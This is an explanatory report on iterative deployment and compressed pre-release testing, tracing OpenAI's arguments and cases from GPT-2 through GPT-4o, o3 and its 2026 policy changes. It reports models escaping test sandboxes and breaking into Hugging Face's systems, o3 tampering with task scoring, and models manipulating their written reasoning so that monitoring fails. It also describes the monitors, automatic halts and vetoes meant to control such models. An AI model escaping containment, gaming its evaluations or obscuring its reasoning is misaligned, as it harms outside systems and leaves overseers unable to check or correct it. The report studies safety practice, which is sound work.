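# Iterative deployment as a safety reason for releasing AI before its testing is complete

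## What iterative deployment is and how models are tested before release

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using the lessons of each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle of its safety work. The argument for it, which can be called the release-to-learn argument, is that real use reveals risks that testing cannot, so early release is itself a safety measure. This argument matters most when a company releases a model before it has finished testing it. Judging such a release requires knowing what the tests are and what a company loses by cutting them short.

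### From training to public use

Developers train a large model in two phases. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or audio. In post-training, the developer adapts it for use, alternating between further training and tests until the results meet the developer's specification. The developer then builds the model into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

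Pre-release evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves before anyone outside the company can use it. Much of it consists of standardised tests. Some measure ordinary skills, such as writing software, and others measure dangerous ones, such as helping with a cyberattack. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the scores. The scores are imperfect guides because test conditions differ from real use, and because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

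Red teaming is less uniform. Testers act as attackers, trying to make the model behave harmfully and adapting their methods to each system. Some work for the developer, and others are outsiders, who often have less access to the model but bring different insights. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results depend heavily on who is on the team, which tools the model can use and how many rounds of attack the testers get, so the time a company allows affects what they find.

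The developer acts on the results according to its safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates it "High" and must have security controls and safeguards in place. If a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates it "Critical" and must halt development until its safeguards and security controls meet a stricter standard.

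Frameworks of this kind commonly require two assessments. The developer first measures the model's capabilities to learn which safeguards it needs. After adding them, the developer examines the remaining risk to learn whether the safeguards work. Sometimes it presents the result as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that cuts either assessment short does not know what that assessment was meant to establish.

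A developer can finish testing a model and still not know whether it is dangerous. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, and released them with extra safeguards as a precaution. This is different from releasing a model before its tests are complete.

After testing, the developer has to decide whether to release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the usual order in established risk management is to analyse the risk, judge it against criteria fixed in advance, and reduce it until it is acceptable. AI companies do fairly well at describing in their policies how they decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and gave ten of them at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols.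 Six companies, including OpenAI, scored 75%, with clear criteria that include who makes the decision and on what basis. These scores cover only written policy, and there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes its safety tests and safeguards. Monitoring starts at the same time. Automated tools track use, staff close the accounts of people who break the law, and engineers fix problems that users run into. If a new model or update turns out badly, the developer can try to withdraw it and restore the earlier version, which is called a rollback. This works only while the model stays on computers that the developer controls, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.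 *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### What sets iterative deployment apart

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of AI systems and applies what it learns from each one to the next. This differs from staged release, in which the developer gives more and more people access to a single system and decides at each stage whether to continue. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines staged release as requiring safety validation before the developer expands access or capabilities. A company can combine the two practices, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and its successor series InstructGPT, both of which began as private betas. But a company that gives a model to everyone on the first day is still deploying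 iteratively if it studies how people use that model and applies the lessons to the next, though those lessons may come too late for the first users.

Ordinary software is also released and then repaired, but a new version of a word processor mostly resembles the old one, so experience carries over. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this point in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ significantly from their predecessors. OpenAI grants part of this in its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

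Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not it is later released to the public. A company can learn a lot this way without giving customers access, although its engineers are not a representative sample of the public. Internal deployment also carries risks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the result.

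### Adding to tests or replacing them

People who defend iterative deployment may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that a developer should fully evaluate a model before release and also learn from its use afterward. The strong claim is that learning from use can replace part of the pre-release evaluation.

The weak and strong claims both start from the observation that tests miss things, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. Suppose a company has planned ten tests, has finished seven, and wants to launch on Monday. Under the weak claim, it runs the other three, launches late, and then watches for whatever all ten missed. Under the strong claim, it launches on Monday and relies on users' experience to show what the three tests would have shown. If users then run into a danger that none of the ten tests could have caught, that is a good reason to watch closely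 after launch, but not to drop the three tests, because the danger would have been missed whether or not the company ran them.

Defenders of the strong claim therefore still have to show that use would expose the dangers the missing tests were meant to find, early enough for the company to limit the damage. They have one good reply, which is that some tests are so poor that skipping them loses the developer almost no information. The known weaknesses of standardised tests give this reply some support. But it applies only to uninformative tests, so a company that relies on it ought to be able to say which tests it considers uninformative.

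Published descriptions of the practice mostly make the weak claim. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists risk analysis before release, including red teaming, as the first step of deployment. It then lists release to a small group of users, pilot studies of new uses, usage checks and incident reviews. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it conducts assessments both before and after deployment. Bengio and colleagues similarly want AI's effects on mental health to be studied both through fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release and through real-world trials with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials".

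Only the strong claim can justify releasing a model before its evaluation is complete. Any test programme could run longer, so "complete" has to be judged against a standard. The fairest standard is the company's own: the tests its framework requires, the time it promised, or the time it gave earlier models. Compressed testing is pre-release evaluation that gets much less time than the developer promised or gave earlier models.

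### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a gradual release as early as 2019, with a language model called GPT-2. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, which was remarkable at the time. It came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (weights).

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would release only a much smaller version of the model, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It kept back the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build something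 similar, and hoped mainly to give the field time to discuss the matter. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May.

| 2019 | Size released to the public | Sizes still held back |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | none |

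Each stage released a different size of the model to the whole public at once, but selected partners studied the larger models first. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI released the third size in August, it wrote that malicious use of that model or a partner's findings could change its plan for the largest.

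Between stages, OpenAI's staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's own account of the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and that these discussions had declined by mid-May. They found a few explicit public plans for misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying one out at scale. They acknowledged that this method would miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups, which do not plan on public forums.

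The other findings were mixed. In the Cornell survey, people gave text from the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small size of that last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, below the rate of at least 99.9% that OpenAI had written in August a working system would probably need.

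OpenAI released the full model on 5 November anyway, citing beneficial uses and "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Part of its reasoning had little to do with what it had learned from the staged release: withholding the model was becoming less useful. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that determined people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI published.

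GPT-2's release is hard to interpret as an experiment, because the nine uneventful months could mean either that the model was never very dangerous or that the cautious release worked. OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, still disagreed about the lesson in 2025. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's intent deserved applause but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's partners were also not fully independent, because OpenAI chose them and their contracts barred them from publishing without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it over unflattering results.

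Before releasing the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI drew on public experience with the smaller models and partners' research on the larger ones. It did not release a model to find out what unfinished tests would have shown. GPT-2 is therefore a precedent for the weak claim that release can add to testing, but it gives little support to the strong claim that release can replace it.

The dispute over iterative deployment has three main positions. OpenAI holds that releasing early and improving step by step is the responsible course, because developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from testing. Some of its critics also favour gradual release but want developers to finish their tests first. Others argue that learning from mistakes does not work when the mistakes cannot be undone.

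## OpenAI's case for learning by release

OpenAI made its case in blog posts, testimony and interviews between 2022 and 2026, and its reasons changed over that time. At first the surprises came from customers using the models in ways nobody at the company had foreseen, but by 2026 the models themselves were behaving in unexpected ways.

### How the case grew

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let their software send requests to the model. In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had learned much more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research. Some customers had misused the model in ways that OpenAI's staff had not predicted or had thought rare. OpenAI added in a footnote that it was not recommending this approach to deployment to every developer or for "all possible AI systems", and that some models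 would benefit more than others from study before deployment. It also expected that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, at the cost of immediate profit.

OpenAI made a more ambitious version of the argument in February 2023, when it described how it was preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to deploy weaker versions first, to minimise situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". On this view, earlier releases give a developer practice, and one that kept its work secret until it had AGI would first run such a system among the public when a mistake would do the most harm. OpenAI added that most expert predictions had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without experience. It also argued that a gradual transition would let people work out what they wanted from AI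 "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) has the plainest version of the argument: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI said that however much it tested, it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology. It therefore released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people", and it offered its most capable models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI also said that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended and before release, and that later systems might sometimes need longer.

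In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that nobody can anticipate every failure, largely because the systems are "still human-directed" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). What they do depends on what people ask of them, and testers cannot list every request in advance. In December, Madry (2023), speaking for OpenAI at a Senate forum, defined iterative deployment as the "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems".

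In March 2025, OpenAI said it now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers would learn little about AGI from present models and could prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2. OpenAI said this disagreement explained why people who expected a sudden break thought the release of ChatGPT had set safety back, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

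OpenAI later softened what it had written about GPT-2. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an earlier version in which the company called this kind of caution "disproportionate" to the models' apparent power. OpenAI has since changed the word to "outsized". The change is small, but "disproportionate" makes the caution sound like a mistake, and OpenAI and its former policy head, Miles Brundage, disagree about whether it was one.

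In July 2026 OpenAI explained that an unreleased model, which could work alone for very long periods, had misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from the failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But OpenAI learned all of this from internal deployment, without releasing the model to anyone outside the company.

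Altman went further in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, published on 23 August 2026. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese edition of the interview, Altman wants to make AI safer through real deployment, incident reports and constant revision, rather than by working out the consequences in a closed laboratory. He thinks that keeping ChatGPT safe for a billion users has already proved the method. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered ...* (2026) quotes his original English: "Society and the model will evolve together." ChatGPT's record is good evidence about the kinds of mistake that ChatGPT has made, but much weaker evidence about models that could do more damage with a single mistake.

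### The argument step by step

Put together, and in its strongest form, OpenAI's argument has five premises:

1. AI progress is continuous. Each model resembles the one before it, so a new danger usually appears first in a mild form.
2. Present systems are weak enough for society to afford their mistakes.
3. Real use reveals risks that tests miss.
4. What developers learn from one system carries over to the next.
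5. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and adapts better when people have used it themselves.

If all five are true, a developer that releases its models in steps will know more when it reaches very powerful AI than one that keeps them in the laboratory, and the rest of society will be better prepared. The premises depend on each other. If AI progressed in leaps, lessons from one model might not apply to the next, and if a mistake were bad enough, it would not matter how much the developer learned from it.

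OpenAI has qualified the claim that progress is continuous. In February 2023 it wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages of the transition to be fast even if the beginning was slow. Steady growth in ability also does not guarantee steady growth in risk. Models can become a little more persistent with each generation until one is persistent enough to find a way out of its test environment, as the model in the July 2026 post did. A developer that had watched only the earlier models would have seen them give up and report back to the user.

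OpenAI's case depends most on the claim that the harm from mistakes will be tolerable, yet the company has argued for this claim least. The February 2023 essay comes closest to stating it, but there the claim holds only for a time, because OpenAI expected the stakes to rise as its systems approached AGI. In the same essay, OpenAI promised to act as if the risks of AGI were existential. The two positions are consistent, because a weak model can be harmless even if a much later successor is not. But someone has to recognize when models stop being harmless, preferably before releasing a harmful one.

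OpenAI gives much more support for the claim that use reveals what tests miss. In 2023 Altman's explanation was that users are unpredictable. In 2026 the company gave a more general explanation, that test conditions never perfectly match those of actual use, which would be true even if every user were well behaved. The claim does depend on the developer being able to see how people use the model and what results. OpenAI noted in 2022 that its lessons were most relevant to other developers who offer models through an API. A company that publishes a model's weights learns far less about this, because people can run the model on their own computers.

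OpenAI has been cautious about whether lessons carry over from one model to the next, and said in 2025 that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. The July 2026 post does describe a way to apply them, which is to turn a failure into a test, use the test to guide further training, and require the next model to pass it. This works best for failures that resemble earlier ones.

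The texts also differ in which premises they support and in what they ask of a developer before release.

| Text | Premises it mainly supports | What it has to say about testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2022 | Use reveals what tests miss | Risk analysis first, then a small group of users |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Continuous progress; affordable mistakes; time to adapt | Independent audits before the release of new systems |
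| OpenAI, April 2023 | Use reveals what tests miss; time to adapt | "Rigorous testing" before any release |
| Altman, June 2023 | Use reveals what tests miss; time to adapt | Extensive testing, partly by outside experts |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Continuous progress; use reveals what tests miss; lessons carry over; time to adapt | Assessments before and after deployment |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Use reveals what tests miss; lessons carry over | Tests before deployment "remain essential" |
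| Altman, August 2026 | Use reveals what tests miss; time to adapt | Prefers real deployment to closed laboratory work |

Every text here except the August interview makes only the weak claim, that learning from use should add to testing. In the interview, Altman leans towards the strong claim, that use can replace some testing, but his preference for real deployment falls well short of a proposal to skip tests.

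The five premises do not imply the strong claim either. A developer could accept all of them, finish its tests, release the model gradually and still learn everything that can be learned from its use. To justify releasing the model before testing is finished, a defender has to add the premise that delay is itself dangerous.

This argument has some merit. Suppose a company tests each model for six months while it trains the next. By the time users discover what is wrong with the first model, the company has made most of the decisions about the second, so delay makes the lessons less useful. The related worry that delay would make each step more abrupt for the public does not apply to a constant delay. If every model comes out six months later, the steps between them stay the same size. They grow only if the company skips a model or takes longer over each successive round of tests.

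Another argument for speed is the need for defence against other AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls this the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, which could, for instance, secure computer systems before attackers get equally good tools. If he is right, testing a defensive model for six months delays its protection by six months. But Pachocki was writing mainly about training, and he warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument also best supports giving a model to defenders, which a company can do without releasing it to everyone.

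### Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT agent

Companies have come closer to the strong claim when explaining particular products. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and users soon reported hostile and erratic replies. About a week after the launch, the Bing team said that it could not build such a product in the laboratory alone and that the only way to improve it was to have people use it. The team had learned that conversations of fifteen or more questions could confuse the chatbot or lead it to reply in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions.

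The public found the fault within days, and Microsoft could respond at once because it ran the service on its own computers. But testers can hold long conversations too. Microsoft's explanation would be more convincing if exposing the fault had taken millions of users, or a use nobody could have imagined.

Altman gave a similar explanation in July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for users. He called it experimental and advised people not to use it for anything high-stakes or give it much personal information until OpenAI had studied it in real use. He expected attackers to try to trick such agents in ways the company could not predict, and said it was important to begin learning from contact with reality. Altman did not say that OpenAI had left out any tests, so this is still the weak claim. This approach still leaves some of the safety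 work to users, and the advice protects only those who hear and follow it.

### When OpenAI said it would change course

OpenAI has always accepted that this argument might stop applying. In February 2023 it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it listed included helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say how much harm would prompt the change, who would decide, or what the new plans would be.

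In March 2025, OpenAI said what it would do if a model's risks became "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It would look for ways to reduce them, and would probably test the model in secure, controlled settings in the meantime. It might deploy the model only in constrained environments or only to trusted users, or it might release things the AI had developed but not the AI itself. For example, a company could publish the design of a new drug without giving anyone access to the model that found it.

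Most of these options expose fewer people to a model while the company keeps learning from it, so they resemble staged release and internal deployment more than stopping. They also weaken the idea that a developer has to choose between the laboratory and the general public, which makes it harder to defend a broad release by arguing that laboratory tests teach too little.

The closest thing to a trigger is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets two thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI (2025), reporting on its voluntary commitments before that year's AI summit in Paris, described the framework as grounded partly in iterative deployment.

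But a company learns that a model has reached a threshold only by testing it. It therefore cannot rely on both the strong claim and thresholds of this kind unless it is sure that the tests it drops would not have shown the model reaching one.

### Safeguards first in autumn 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI began to change its rules after models in its internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The earlier case for release had treated laboratory testing as safe but not informative enough, whereas these tests did harm outside the company.

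On 18 August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The interview in which Altman praised learning by deployment was published five days after the announcement.

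Pachocki explained the reasoning on 6 September, writing, "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". He thought that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three. He also reported that OpenAI was gradually losing its main way of checking how models behave, which is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer, because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and becoming much more capable without it. This weakens an important part of the case for learning by release, because people can learn from watching a system only if they can understand what they see.

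In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model is much like the last, because if every level brings new complexity, developers should expect some of what they learned at the previous level to no longer apply.

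Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The document has to cover training for aligned behaviour, isolation of the model and live monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the people running the training have to respond. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause and publish the findings.

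The vetoes let dissenters stop a run, which gives them far more power than they had under the 2025 framework. Under that framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations that OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject. But only senior OpenAI employees hold the vetoes, and Bu reported that the company was still putting the guidelines into practice.

On 18 November OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives more details. OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they stop the work automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. During internal deployment the company tests the model's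 alignment and monitors it closely, and at public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. This resembles the method in the July post, in which OpenAI's own staff encountered the failures first.

Pachocki then proposed limits for the whole industry, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score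 of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They had sounded quite different in May 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with Sutskever, argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and concluded that "we have to get it right".

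### Has OpenAI applied its conditions or dropped the doctrine?

Much of this looks like OpenAI doing what it had said it would do. In its February 2023 essay, it had called for public standards on when to stop a training run and for an eventual agreement among the most advanced developers to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. In its 2025 principles, it had named controlled settings as an option for dangerous models. OpenAI still expects to learn as it goes. It wrote that the September guidelines would evolve with experience, and under the November proposal the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In its policy blueprint, it recommends that governments take the same approach by agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as they learn.

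The burden of proof has changed. In 2023 OpenAI planned to deploy its systems, learn from them, and change course if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. Under the November proposal, a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before it may go further. For systems beyond such a threshold, OpenAI no longer assumes that society can withstand the mistakes. It also does not assume that good behaviour would be enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI ..." (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

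OpenAI most likely still favors iterative deployment for models whose mistakes it believes it can contain, but now wants evidence before releasing others. It has not said where it draws the line between the two. Constantin noted that the November post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one did not. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post.

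Downes is right about the text, but OpenAI has done more than publish proposals. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". A pause that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence of a change of mind than a limit with no number attached. Still, the pause followed an incident, whereas the new proposals are supposed to require proof before one happens.

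The September guidelines concern whether a training run may continue, and the November proposal concerns how capable models may become. Even a complete version of these rules would not set how long a developer must test a finished model before the public can use it. A company could write a careful safety case for every training run and still give its testers only a few days with the finished model.

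## Releases with shortened or unfinished testing and the reasons given

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Google released several models after much shorter testing than earlier models had received, or without publishing their test results. These are separate failings, because a company that delays its report may still know the results. Only skipped or shortened tests bear directly on the strong claim that use after release can replace some testing. But outsiders usually learn about the tests from the report, so without one they cannot tell whether the company cut its testing or just didn't publish the results.

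A company makes the strong claim only if it gives learning from use as its reason for testing less. In most of these cases, the company gave a different reason.

### The six months spent on GPT-4

Testing periods are usually compared with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after more than six months of safety work. Those months also went into fixing what the tests had found, so comparing them with a single week of tests exaggerates the decline in testing time. OpenAI described the safety work as an effort across the whole organisation, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content.

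Outside testers did have six months to review GPT-4, though, and found worrying capabilities only after two, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report. This is an anonymous recollection, but it bears on every later case. If the testers took two months because there was a lot of work, OpenAI could make up for a shorter schedule by hiring more people or automating the work. But if somebody first had to notice something odd and think of a new way to probe it, a bigger team with one week would probably still have missed it.

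### GPT-4o and the one-week evaluation

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that can take in and produce text, speech and images. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was only a few months old. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

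A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected this, and in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the test results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

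The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company could have responded to a bad result by changing what it launched, without cancelling the event. The warning to the advisory group is more troubling, because a team can run every planned test in a week and still lack the time to work out what a strange result means or to order a further test.

Outside red teaming took much longer than a week. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, about three months after the launch, reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June, so the work continued for weeks after the public got GPT-4o. In the last phase, 65 testers held live voice conversations with the model in the ChatGPT phone app. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, so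 the late red teaming probably dealt mostly with features the public did not yet have.

If so, OpenAI staged this part of the release in the ordinary sense, and the extra time was useful. During testing, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, and it added a filter that cuts off any voice outside an approved set.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium or below. The employees who complained had also expected the model to pass. They objected that the company had set the release date before it had the results, and the model's passing does not resolve that objection.

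Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The preparedness team member recalled that the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." They defended the release by saying the tests were complete, and treated the short schedule as a mistake. Neither argued that users would reveal whatever a week of testing had missed.

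### o3 and the move from months to days

OpenAI's testers soon complained of short schedules again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for catastrophic risks, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved before training was finished) one week before the model's release in February 2025.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. It cited eight people familiar with the testing, according to the news summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was then about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed the company's wish to keep up with its competitors. One person who was testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety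 testing when [the technology] was less important."

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two technical complaints the sources had besides the lack of time. One was that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the models it released. Further training can change what a model can or will do, so a result for a checkpoint may not hold for the released model.

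The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular kind of material. Testers can fine-tune a version of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as helping to make a biological weapon, to estimate how much help a determined and well-equipped misuser might get from it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older and weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

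OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no agreed standard exists for tests with fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A spokesperson later told Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

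The system card that OpenAI (2025) published with o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April partly supports the complaint about checkpoints. OpenAI reported that it had run automated evaluations throughout training and a final round on the launch candidates, the versions it meant to release. It had also offered outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates. However, some of the slower work by outside experts was on earlier checkpoints, which METR tested over 15 days.

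Although fifteen days is much less than six months, METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR did not conclude that the model posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that tests of a fully trained model can give outsiders only limited assurance, and suggested testing models during development as well. A longer wait before launch would not have addressed that concern.

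OpenAI's reply on fine-tuning is weaker. The company said it had custom-trained some versions for its tests, and gave the example of a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use such a model to measure the system's existing capabilities, but the fine-tuning tests were meant to measure how much someone could improve those capabilities by training the system for dangerous tasks.

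The day before OpenAI released o3, it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that no longer included its promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI may have finished the tests required by the new version before releasing o3, but it had probably left out some required by the previous one.

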